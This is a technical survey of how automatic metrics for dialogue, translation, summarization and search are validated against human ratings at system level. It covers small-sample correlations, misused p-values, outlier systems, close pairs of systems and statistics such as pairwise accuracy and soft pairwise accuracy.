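For each dataset, Mehri and Eskenazi chose 60 points in conversations and collected several replies to each. Three dialogue researchers rated every reply for overall quality from 1 to 5. On Topical-Chat, the evaluation covered five systems. Four were the same model with different rules for choosing the next word. One always took the most likely word, and the other three used nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the most likely words. The fifth system was a person who wrote new replies. On PersonaChat, the evaluation covered three models and a human writer. The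 researchers also rated the original replies from the datasets, but the evaluation left them out.

| Topical-Chat | Average rating | PersonaChat | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 4.80 | Human writer | 4.80 |
| Most likely word | 2.76 | Sequence-to-sequence model | 3.47 |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.3 | 2.40 | Memory network | 3.25 |
| Nucleus sampling, 0.7 | 2.39 | Language model | 2.98 |
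| Nucleus sampling, 0.5 | 2.29 | – | – |

The numbers after "nucleus sampling" are the share of total probability that the most likely words must cover. The published correlations confirm that the human writer counted as a system. Without ties, Spearman's correlation can change only in steps of 0.1 with five systems and 0.2 with four, and all the published values fit this pattern except in one tied case.

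The average human ratings of two Topical-Chat systems differ by only 0.01. Each average comes from 180 ratings, so this gap amounts to one or two rating points in total. If a few ratings had been one point lower or higher, the human ranking would have been different.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain this order is. If the average ratings of single replies have a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, the difference between two systems' averages has a standard error of about 0.18. If the observed gaps are also the true ones, then in a repeat of the study with new conversations, the system at 2.40 would beat the one at 2.39 only about 52% of the time and the one at 2.29 about 73% of the time. Even a metric that measured quality perfectly would match the observed order of the closest pair only about half the time. Wei and Jia warn that a correlation can be high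 because the human and metric averages happened to line up in one round of data collection, and that a repeat could turn out differently.

The human writer, by contrast, was easy to rank. On Topical-Chat, the writer's average was two points above the best machine's. A metric that could only tell human replies from machine replies would have a one in 24 chance of ranking all five systems perfectly. On PersonaChat, its chance would be one in six.

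The two perfect rankings are still some evidence for USR. A metric that ranked at random would achieve both once in 2,880 attempts ($120 \times 24$), and one that could only distinguish the human writer from the rest would do so once in 144. These odds assume a metric fixed in advance, but Mehri and Eskenazi chose USR's components separately for each dataset by how well they matched the human ratings. USR very likely detects large differences in quality, but these data can't show whether it can rank two similar chatbots.

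### What the other metrics scored

Other metrics did almost as well as USR on the same systems. On Topical-Chat, seven of the 13 rival metrics, including METEOR and versions of BLEU, had a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.9. USR did better than each of them only by putting one more pair of neighboring systems in the right order. METEOR had a higher Pearson correlation than USR, 0.94 against 0.93.

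On PersonaChat, F-1, a simple word-overlap score, also ranked the four systems perfectly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.996 against 0.81 for USR. But its turn-level correlation there was only about 0.14, and it is easy to game. Mehri and Eskenazi found that a "chatbot" that always produced the ten most common tokens in Topical-Chat ("i", "the", "that" and so on) got a higher F-1 score than a trained model.

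Small changes to a metric could also have a large effect on its system-level correlation. Mehri and Eskenazi ran BERTScore with a smaller and a larger version of its language model. On PersonaChat, the turn-level correlations were similar, at 0.17 and 0.15, but the system-level correlations were 0.8 and 0.0. With only four systems, a few changes in the order of their average scores are enough to make a seemingly good metric look useless.

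### The reported p-value

Mehri and Eskenazi state that USR "significantly (p < 0.01) outperforms all other metrics" at the system level. On PersonaChat, USR and F-1 both had a Spearman correlation of 1.0, so USR did not outperform F-1. PersonaChat also has only four systems, and with four systems even a perfect correlation cannot reach p < 0.01. Its exact p-value is 1/24, or 0.042, in a one-sided test and 0.083 in a two-sided test. On Topical-Chat, which has five systems, the p-value is below 0.01 only in a one-sided test (0.0083, compared with 0.017 in a two-sided test).

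The paper doesn't name the software behind its p-values, but a common formula can produce a figure this low. It converts Spearman's correlation to

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{N-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and looks up $t$ in a standard distribution. When $\rho$ is 1, the denominator is zero, $t$ is infinite and the p-value is 0, even with three systems, where the exact two-sided value is 0.33.

*Spearman correlation coefficient*, a guide from the widely used Python library SciPy, warns that this approximation is accurate only when there are many observations. An older SciPy manual page describes the approximate p-values as reasonable only for datasets with more than about 500 points. For small samples, the guide suggests a permutation test, which pairs the two lists of scores in every possible way and counts how often the correlation is at least as extreme as the observed one. This test gives the exact probabilities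 above.

The approximation also matters for imperfect rankings. With five systems and a correlation of 0.9, it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.037, which looks significant, but the exact value is 0.083.

### Many metrics on the same few systems

Yeh and colleagues tested 23 metrics on ten datasets, including the two from the USR paper. The table shows system-level Spearman correlations for five of the metrics, with the number of systems in brackets. RUBER is an early trained metric that compares a reply with both the conversation and a human reference. DEB is a later trained metric whose training data included deliberately misleading replies.

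| Metric | Topical-Chat (5) | PersonaChat (4) | ConvAI2 (4) | DailyDialog (2) | EmpatheticDialogues (2) | DSTC6 (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| RUBER | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| GRADE | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| DEB | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| BERTScore | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | 0.27 |

(Yeh and colleagues list 11 systems for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, apparently the wrong way round. DSTC9 had 11 chatbots, and on DSTC6 they count a Pearson correlation of 0.487 as significant, which it would be with 20 systems but not with 11.)

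USR's system-level rank correlation on Topical-Chat fell from 1.0 to 0.9 in this retest because one pair of neighboring systems changed places. But its scores for single replies agreed with the human ratings almost exactly as well as before, with a turn-level Pearson correlation of 0.41, and its system-level Pearson correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.97.

RUBER now had a correlation of 1.0 on both of the USR paper's datasets, as USR had before. This was weak evidence that RUBER was a good metric, because it did much worse on other systems. ConvAI2 is a modified version of PersonaChat, so the conversations are similar, but on four different systems, none of them a human writer, RUBER's correlation was −0.4. On the 20 systems of DSTC6, it was close to zero.

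When a dataset has only two systems, every system-level correlation is +1 or −1, because two points always lie on a straight line. The result depends only on which system gets the higher average, however small the lead. Yeh and colleagues caution that system-level correlation is much less informative on the two datasets of this kind. Their table nevertheless leaves the Spearman values unmarked, which in their notation means statistically significant. The exact two-sided p-value is 1, because the two possible results are equally extreme.

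Results for the metric GRADE show how misleading such a figure can be. *GRADE* (2020) introduced the metric, which measures coherence by comparing the topics of a reply with those of the conversation. The test data contain nearly 12,000 crowd ratings of 1,200 replies, with 150 replies from each system on each dataset. On DailyDialog, the Pearson correlation between GRADE's scores and the human ratings was 0.26 for replies from one system and 0.36 for replies from the other, both statistically significant.

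Yeh and colleagues pooled the same replies and found a turn-level correlation of 0.28 for GRADE, the second highest of all the metrics on this dataset. GRADE's system-level correlation was −1 because it gave the higher average score to the system that people rated lower. A metric with a true correlation of 0.9 would put two systems in the wrong order about one time in seven. ADEM, an older metric, had a system-level correlation of +1, although its turn-level correlation of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

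All the metrics are also compared with the same human ranking. If the raters happened to put the wrong system first on DailyDialog, every −1 in that column should be +1, and vice versa.

Sample size alone does not explain the low correlations on DSTC6. Its conversations come from Twitter, and its systems all build on one basic design, so they may be closer in quality and harder to rank. Even with 20 systems, the confidence intervals are wide. An approximate version of Fisher's method gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 for GRADE's correlation of 0.61, and about −0.2 to 0.6 for BERTScore's 0.27.

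### Luck among many metrics

When many metrics are tested on the same few systems, at least one is likely to do well by luck. If 23 useless metrics each have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four systems perfectly, the expected number of perfect rankings is about one. If the metrics are also independent, the chance of at least one perfect ranking is 62%. With five systems, the expected number falls to 0.2 and the chance of at least one falls to 18%.

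The next table compares the expected numbers of perfect rankings with the numbers that Yeh and colleagues found. FlowScore can't score short conversations, so three of the datasets have results for only 22 metrics.

| Dataset | Systems | Metrics | Perfect rankings expected by luck | Perfect rankings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 5 | 23 | 0.2 | 2 |
| PersonaChat | 4 | 23 | 1.0 | 6 |
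| ConvAI2 | 4 | 22 | 0.9 | 4 |
| DailyDialog | 2 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 2 | 22 | 11 | 19 |

On DailyDialog, the metrics did slightly worse than coin flips would. On the other datasets, there were more perfect rankings than expected by luck, so at least some of the metrics probably contain useful information, but the table can't show which ones. On PersonaChat, a metric that recognizes the human writer and otherwise guesses has a one in six chance of ranking the systems perfectly. If all 23 metrics were like this, about four would be expected to do so, which is close to the six that did.

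The 19 successes on EmpatheticDialogues are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all 19 metrics ranked the same pair of systems and many of them work in similar ways. Yeh and colleagues found that BERT-RUBER, PONE, GRADE and USL-H tend to give similar scores, probably because they share training data and a language model. Such similarity doesn't change the number of metrics expected to rank the pair correctly by chance, but if one of these four does, the others probably will too.

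The same arithmetic applies to a team that develops a single metric. If the team tries 24 useless versions on four systems, on average one of them will rank the systems perfectly, and the team is likely to publish that one. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) note that many metrics did disproportionately well on the datasets from their own papers, and suggest that researchers often tune their metrics to these datasets unintentionally. They call for datasets with many more systems.

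### The same metrics on 99 systems

For one such dataset, ComperDial, Wakaki and colleagues collected replies from 97 chatbots in a competition and from two human writers. Each of the 99 produced 105 replies, which trained annotators rated from 1 to 5. As in PersonaChat, the speakers have assigned personalities. The table gives system-level Spearman correlations on both datasets. The PersonaChat figure for F-1 comes from Mehri and Eskenazi, and the others in that column from Yeh and colleagues.

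| Metric | PersonaChat, 4 systems | ComperDial, 99 systems |
|---|---|---|
| F-1 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | 0.08 |
| BLEURT | 0.0 | 0.87 |

BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings of translations, seemed useless on four systems, while F-1 seemed perfect. On 99 systems, BLEURT was by far the best of the four metrics, and F-1's correlation was not significantly different from zero. Chance also affects the correlations much less in the larger sample, where the approximate 95% intervals are 0.8 to 0.9 for BLEURT and −0.1 to 0.3 for F-1.

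F-1 may also have collapsed partly because the competition's leaderboard ranked entries by it, so some teams may have tuned their chatbots to score well on F-1 without improving the replies. The 99 systems also probably provide less evidence than 99 independent systems would, because all the entries in one of the competition's two tracks used GPT-3.5 and differed mainly in their prompts.

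## How does the choice of systems change the correlation?

A system-level correlation depends on the systems in the study as well as on the metric. Systems are easier to rank when they differ greatly in quality, so even a crude metric can do it. When they are nearly equal, a good metric can fail. Statisticians call a similar effect in university admissions testing restriction of range. A test may predict grades well across all applicants but poorly among the students who get in, because nearly all of them had high scores.

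In the running example, quality has a variance of 0.1 across systems, and the noise model gives an expected correlation of 0.92 for averages over 100 outputs. If the systems were more similar, with a quality variance of only 0.01, the expected correlation would fall to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.009), or 0.53, even though the noise variance would still be 0.009.

| Variance in quality | 100 outputs, no bias | 1,000 outputs, no bias | Unlimited outputs, bias variance of 0.01 |
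|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

If all the error is noise, scoring ten times as many outputs makes up for a tenfold drop in the variance between systems, but it can't make up for system-specific bias. The bias in the last column has little effect on the ranking when the systems are very different, but makes the ranking unreliable when they are similar.

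### Outlier systems

One very bad system can widen the range of quality enough to make a poor metric look excellent. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined this problem in data from WMT's 2019 metrics task, which covered 18 translation directions with typically 10 to 15 systems each. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100, and where enough raters were available, most systems had 1,500 to 2,500 ratings.

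English–German had 22 systems, including two outliers. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 at random. Whenever the sample included the more extreme outlier, the metrics' Pearson correlations with the human scores were all above 0.97. When it included neither, the correlations varied much more from sample to sample, and YiSi-1 and the trained metric ESIM usually had far higher correlations than BLEU.

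To find outliers, they used a rule based on medians. For human scores $s$, they computed the median absolute deviation,

$$\mathrm{MAD} = 1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\big(|s-\mathrm{median}(s)|\big)$$

and removed every system more than 2.5 MADs from the median. The factor 1.483 makes the MAD match the standard deviation for normally distributed scores.

Suppose seven systems have human scores of −1.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The median is 0 and the MAD is about 0.30, so the worst system is 5 MADs below the median and the rule removes it. A rule based on the mean and standard deviation would keep it, because its low score pulls the mean down to −0.17 and raises the standard deviation to 0.61. That leaves the worst system only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

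The rule does not use the metric's scores, because removing a system with an ordinary human score but a strange metric score would hide evidence of an error by the metric.

Twelve of the 18 directions contained outliers. The table shows Pearson correlations for English–German with and without the outliers. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and YiSi-2 is a version of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

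| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 |

The last column comes from the standard correction for restriction of range. If a metric's averages follow the human averages along a straight line, with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation changes from $r$ to $r'$ according to

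$$\frac{r'}{\sqrt{1-r'^2}} = u\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

where $u$ is the new standard deviation of the human scores divided by the old one. A value of 0.35, chosen to fit the first five metrics, reproduces all five correlations to within 0.03. Their fall therefore needs no explanation beyond the narrower range. YiSi-2 fell much further than the formula predicts. It had correctly given the worst system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to quality.

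Removing the outliers also reveals differences between the metrics. With all 22 systems, BLEU seems almost as good as ESIM (a correlation of 0.97 against 0.99), but without the outliers it is clearly worse (0.81 against 0.93). For English–Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the number of systems dropped from 11 to 9.

In some directions, removing outliers raised the correlation. Most metrics scored the outlier in Gujarati–English too high, and without it BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-2's from −0.57 to 0.82. In English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a bad system, and removing that system changed its correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Giving a bad system a high score is a serious fault in a metric, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

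The rule can also remove more than isolated systems. In French–German, it discarded three of the ten systems, which might be better described as a separate group.

As *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts, the sensitivity of Pearson's coefficient to outliers led researchers to adopt pairwise accuracy instead.

### Do metrics fail on strong systems?

The 2019 task organizers had also sorted the systems by human score and recomputed the correlations for smaller and smaller groups of the best ones. In seven of the 18 directions, the correlations fell as the groups shrank, and with only the top four systems they were close to zero or negative. Metrics seemed to stop working once translations became good.

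Mathur and colleagues doubted this explanation. If high quality caused the decline, the correlation should fall in the four translation directions where the best systems came close to human translators. It fell in German–English and English–German, but stayed the same in English–Russian and rose in English–Chinese. It also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

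In the organizers' method, a group of better systems was also always a smaller group, so quality and group size changed together. Mathur and colleagues therefore kept the size fixed. They started with the four worst systems and moved up the ranking one system at a time, computing the correlation for each group of four. In German–English, BLEU and chrF had a correlation of about +1 for the systems ranked second to fifth. Replacing the fifth-ranked system with the top-ranked one changed the correlation to about −1. ESIM showed the opposite pattern.

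Such swings are normal in samples this small. If metric and human scores are unrelated and normally distributed, Pearson's coefficient for four systems is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The correlations were steadier with windows of eight systems. Across all directions, they showed no consistent trend as quality rose.

Mathur and colleagues suggest that the low correlations come more from the systems being close in quality than from their being strong. The human scores of four neighboring systems may not even differ significantly, so any correlation could be due to chance. Strong systems are often close together, so restriction of range alone would produce the pattern that the organizers found. But 10 to 15 systems per direction are too few to rule out that the metrics really are weaker on strong systems.

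### Wrong decisions about pairs of systems

Researchers usually want to know whether one system is better than another. Mathur and colleagues measured how often metrics are wrong about this, using 1,362 pairs of systems from all the translation directions. For each pair, they tested whether the metric scores differed significantly and whether the human scores did.

| Difference in BLEU | Difference in human scores |
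|---|---|
| Not significant | Significant in about half of the pairs |
| Significant, up to 3 points | Not significant in more than half of the pairs |
| Significant, 3 to 5 points | Not significant in about a quarter of the pairs |

At the time, most papers reported gains of 1 or 2 BLEU points. People judged gains of that size to be real improvements only about half the time. Requiring a minimum gain for publication would not solve the problem, because the minimum would have to be very large to exclude most false improvements, and it would then exclude many real ones.

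The metrics chrF, YiSi-1 and ESIM made fewer errors than BLEU and TER, and the differences they missed were smaller. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five. The metrics may share a bias, but an error in the human ratings would also make all five look wrong together. With more ratings, some pairs without a significant difference in human scores may also turn out to differ.

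### Testing metrics on close pairs

In summarization, there is an equally wide gap between the quality differences in validation studies and those in everyday use. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth surveyed recent papers that reported results on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles, and found an average improvement of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in single words. Yet the systems in REALSumm, a dataset for testing metrics, form low, medium and high groups about 5 ROUGE points apart. A metric that correctly ranks many pairs of systems this far apart gets a high correlation even if it fails on pairs that are close in quality.

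Deutsch, Dror and Roth proposed two changes to the usual test, the first of which reduces noise. People had rated summaries of only 100 articles per system, and earlier studies averaged the metric over the same 100. The first change was to average it over all 11,490 articles in the test set, as developers do when they use a metric. This cut the noise variance of the metric averages by about 99%, as the noise model predicts for roughly 115 times as many outputs.

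The metrics' rankings also became much more stable. Two rankings from the same metric, each based on a random sample of 100 articles, typically had a Kendall correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. With samples as large as the test set, the correlation was close to 1. The confidence intervals for the correlation with human ratings narrowed by 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. Much uncertainty remained because the human averages still came from 100 articles, and two such human rankings had a correlation of at most about 0.85.

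The second change restricts the test to pairs of systems whose metric scores differ by no more than a chosen amount, again using Kendall's $\tau$ to measure agreement. For ROUGE-1, the close pairs in the table differ by less than 0.5 points, the average gain in published papers. For BERTScore, they are the 20% of pairs with the most similar scores.

| Metric and dataset | $\tau$, all pairs | $\tau$, close pairs |
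|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 on SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1 on REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.0 |
| BERTScore on SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

On these data, a typical published gain in ROUGE-1 told researchers almost nothing about which system people would prefer.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when two systems' metric scores are almost identical, the difference between them is mostly error, even for a very good metric. As the permitted difference shrinks, the accuracy of any imperfect metric approaches chance. The result for ROUGE-1 matters because researchers publish gains of half a point.

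These correlations are also computed from few pairs. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and the closest 20% are only 24. A $\tau$ of 0.08 means that the metric ordered about 13 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly, and BERTScore's 0.42 means about 17 and 7. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't because they share systems, $\tau$ would have a standard error of about 0.2. So 24 pairs are too few to distinguish a useless metric from one with a modest ability to rank close systems.

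Deutsch, Dror and Roth find the positive correlation over all pairs somewhat reassuring, because many small improvements in ROUGE should eventually add up to a real improvement, even if some are illusory. This reasoning could fail if developers learn to exploit a metric's bias, because the illusory gains would then add up too.

### Noise in the human ratings of close pairs

A low correlation on close pairs can be the raters' fault as much as the metric's. Suppose that for systems $i$ and $k$, the human averages show the true order with probability $P^h_{ik}$ and the metric averages do so with probability $P^m_{ik}$. If their errors are independent and there are no ties, the expected Kendall correlation over $N$ systems is

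$$E[\tau] = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}(2P^h_{ik}-1)(2P^m_{ik}-1)$$

In the running example, averaging 100 outputs per system gives a 76% chance of ranking two systems correctly when their quality differs by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If every pair in a test were this close and the human averages also had a 76% chance of ranking each pair correctly, the expected $\tau$ would be only 0.52 for a flawless metric and 0.27 for a metric as noisy as the human ratings.

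*STRABLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, applies similar reasoning to two independent benchmarks that rank the same models. As both benchmarks grow, the remaining disagreement between their rankings depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. Human and metric rankings would behave the same way if their errors were independent and unbiased, so the last pairs they disagreed on would be the systems closest in quality. If the metric is biased, the rankings can continue to disagree on pairs that are further apart too.

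Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that tests of language-model judges already put too much weight on close pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and lets it beat item $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

When two items differ in strength by 0.1, the stronger one wins 52% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is hardly an error. When they differ by 3, the stronger one wins 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is strong evidence that the judge is wrong.

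Brocai and Becker simulated judges that agreed with human choices exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong, so a test that only counts agreements would have scored them all equally. The judges whose errors were spread evenly over all pairs produced much better rankings than those whose errors were concentrated on distant pairs.

They also had six small language models compare school texts or student essays in pairs, and ranked the texts by the results. For each model, they measured how often it chose the same text after the two texts swapped places. On the most distant quarter of pairs, this consistency correlated at 0.90 with how well the model's ranking matched the human one. On the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.25 and not significant. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B was consistent on just 9% of close pairs and 46% of distant ones. GPT-5.4-nano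 was far more consistent on both, but the two models' rankings matched the human one about equally well.

These results are compatible with those of Deutsch, Dror and Roth, because the goals differ. Errors on close pairs matter a great deal to a developer choosing between a new system and a slightly older one, but hardly matter to someone who wants a rough ranking of 200 essays of very different quality. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and for leaderboards of similar systems.

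### Recent evidence on close systems

Studies of search engines often compare larger sets of systems. A search system's score is an average over queries and depends on labels that mark which passages are relevant. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) compared how 75 systems ranked under human labels and under labels from Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model. The systems came from a 2024 competition run by TREC, a conference for testing search systems. The table shows how well the two rankings agreed, where the top systems are those that ranked highest under human labels.

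| Systems | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The system that ranked first with Umbrela's labels ranked fifth with human labels, and the system that ranked first with human labels ranked sixth with Umbrela's. Clarke and Dietz conclude that Umbrela can't reliably show that a new system beats the best existing ones. They also note that people had judged only 27 queries, so noise in the human scores may explain part of the disagreement.

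The drop at the top is sometimes less steep. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, studied GPT-4's labels for five earlier TREC competitions with 35 to 100 systems each. On NDCG, a standard measure of search quality, Kendall's $\tau$ ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and a version of $\tau$ that gives more weight to errors near the top ranged from 0.77 to 0.85. With average precision, another common measure, the drop was larger, from 0.62–0.85 to 0.49–0.72.

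Otero and colleagues also looked at pairs of systems whose NDCG scores did not differ significantly with human labels. With GPT-4's labels, 54–94% of these pairs did differ significantly, partly because GPT-4 had labeled many more queries. With equal numbers of queries, the share was still 36–67%. Otero and colleagues treat these cases as false positives, but a test on 43 to 82 queries can easily miss a real difference. The two sets of labels also covered different queries, which adds to the disagreement.

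Some judges agree with people even when the systems are similar. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The answers covered 33 pairings of chatbots, with about 120 user votes for each pairing. Voters significantly preferred one chatbot in 23 of the 33 pairings, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each favored the same chatbot as the voters in 22 of those 23.

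Those two judges also needed less data than the voters did. In repeated random samples of 25 verdicts, each judge matched the voters' overall preference at least 95% of the time on 22 of the 23 pairs, while samples of 25 votes did so on only 15. But across all five judges, the Kendall correlation with the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so some judges were much worse than others at ranking similar systems.

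*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) introduces a metric for written reports that generates questions and checks whether a report answers them. The paper tests the metric on 59 systems and then on only the 12 that the competing teams had marked as their best. Kendall's $\tau$ rose by 0.01, and it changed more for weaker versions of the metric. The small change is encouraging, but keeping one system per team also removes near-duplicates, so the 12 systems may have been no closer in quality than the full 59.

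Organizers can also widen the differences between systems through their choice of inputs. For WMT's 2025 task, Lavie and colleagues chose systems that covered a wide range of quality. People rated translations of only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. Selecting texts this way avoids collecting ratings for nearly identical translations, but it makes the systems easier to tell apart than they would be on ordinary text.

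## Which statistics and study designs make system-level tests more informative?

Pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human ratings, is much less sensitive to outlier systems than Pearson's correlation. Ten systems form 45 pairs. If a metric orders 36 of them as people do, its pairwise accuracy is 80%, and Kendall's $\tau$ is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so either figure gives the other:

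$$\tau = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

A useless metric averages 50% accuracy, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of zero. Wei and Jia measured ranking error, which is 100% minus accuracy, so BLEU's error of 14.1% is an accuracy of 85.9%.

### Accuracy over thousands of pairs

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used pairwise accuracy to find which metric best identifies the better of two translation systems. They had 2.3 million human ratings of 4,380 systems, which Microsoft had collected over almost three years in 232 translation directions. Each round of ratings compared two to four systems on the same set of about 500 sentences, and each rater scored equally many translations from each system, so hard sentences and strict raters affected those systems alike. Many of the comparisons were between Microsoft's best model and a candidate to replace it, which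 is the kind of choice developers face.

Kocmi and colleagues compared systems only within a round, which gave 3,344 pairs. They rejected Pearson's and Spearman's correlations because the scores of some metrics, including COMET, covered different ranges in different languages. Pairwise accuracy uses only the order of two systems, so it can combine results from all the languages.

The table shows the accuracy of five metrics. COMET-src is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

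| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with a significant human difference | Other 1,627 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 70% |
| COMET-src | 83.2% | 95.3% | 70% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% | 64% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 61% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 60% |

Even for system pairs whose human ratings did not differ significantly, COMET matched the order of the average ratings 70% of the time, so those averages contained some information. On the 1,176 pairs with the clearest human differences (p < 0.001), COMET matched the human order 99.2% of the time and BLEU 94.6%. The remaining disagreements could be errors by the metrics or by the raters.

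The dataset was also large enough to measure accuracy separately for particular kinds of text. On 78 pairs of systems that translated parliamentary discussions, COMET's accuracy was 93.6% and BLEU's was 61.5%. A metric can therefore be less accurate on the texts a developer cares about than it is overall.

### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

In Microsoft's data, each system belongs to an average of about 1.5 pairs. In a study of ten systems, which form 45 pairs, each belongs to nine. If a metric greatly overrates one system, it can get all nine of those pairs wrong. Some results also follow from others, because a metric that ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. Ten systems can be ordered in only 3.6 million ways, while 45 results that varied freely would have about 35 trillion combinations.

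Treating pairs of systems as independent can greatly overstate the significance of a result. Suppose a metric correctly orders 29 of the 45 pairs formed by ten systems, an accuracy of 64%. If the pairs were independent coin flips, a useless metric would do at least this well about 4% of the time. A metric that ranks the ten systems at random actually does so about 15% of the time. For $N$ systems ranked at random, the variance of the accuracy is $(2N+5)/9$ times what it would be with independent pairs, so with ten systems the 45 pairs are equivalent to only about 16 independent ones.

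When there are few systems, a metric can rank them perfectly by luck, and using pairwise accuracy doesn't solve this problem. A valid test or confidence interval has to treat the systems, rather than the pairs, as the sample.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy also counts each pair as completely right or completely wrong, even if the human averages are nearly equal. A few different ratings could then reverse the verdict on the metric. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which measures whether the metric scores and the human ratings give equally strong evidence about each pair:

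$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ik}-p^m_{ik}\right|\right)$$

Here $p^h_{ik}$ is a one-sided p-value from the human scores, the probability that system $i$ would lead system $k$ by at least the observed amount if the two were equally good. A value near 0 is strong evidence that $i$ is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that $k$ is better, and 0.5 favors neither. $p^m_{ik}$ is the same p-value computed from the metric's scores.

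Suppose raters give system A an average of 80.0 and system B an average of 78.5 on the same 500 sentences. In each shuffle, a computer swaps the two systems' scores on each sentence with probability one half, then recalculates the difference between the averages. If A leads by 1.5 points or more in 20 of 1,000 shuffles, $p^h$ is 0.02. If the same procedure gives a $p^m$ of 0.30 for the metric's scores, the pair contributes 1 − |0.02 − 0.30|, or 0.72. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 1, because A has the higher average under both the metric and the raters.

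| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |

When the ratings and the metric both give strong evidence of a difference between the systems, as in the second row, the two measures nearly agree. In the third row, neither the ratings nor the metric distinguishes the systems, so SPA gives almost full credit even though their averages rank the systems in opposite orders.

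The last row is more debatable. The metric's scores clearly favor one system, while the human ratings barely distinguish the two. The metric may be biased, or it may be right and less noisy than the raters. In the second case, more ratings would bring $p^h$ closer to $p^m$. SPA therefore measures agreement with a particular human evaluation, including the uncertainty from its limited size.

Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on six sets of translations from WMT's 2022 and 2023 tasks, each with 12 to 15 systems and 20 to 25 metrics. They removed systems at random and checked how much the ranking of the metrics changed. On all six sets, the ranking was more stable with SPA than with pairwise accuracy. In a separate test on two metrics, SPA also had narrower confidence intervals than pairwise accuracy when fewer sentences were available.

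SPA also distinguished more metrics from each other. The 14 English–German systems of 2022 form 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values. The 21 metrics took only 11 of these, and five metrics had the same accuracy. SPA gave each metric a different value and raised the number of significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of 210 comparisons. The average increase over the six sets was 31%.

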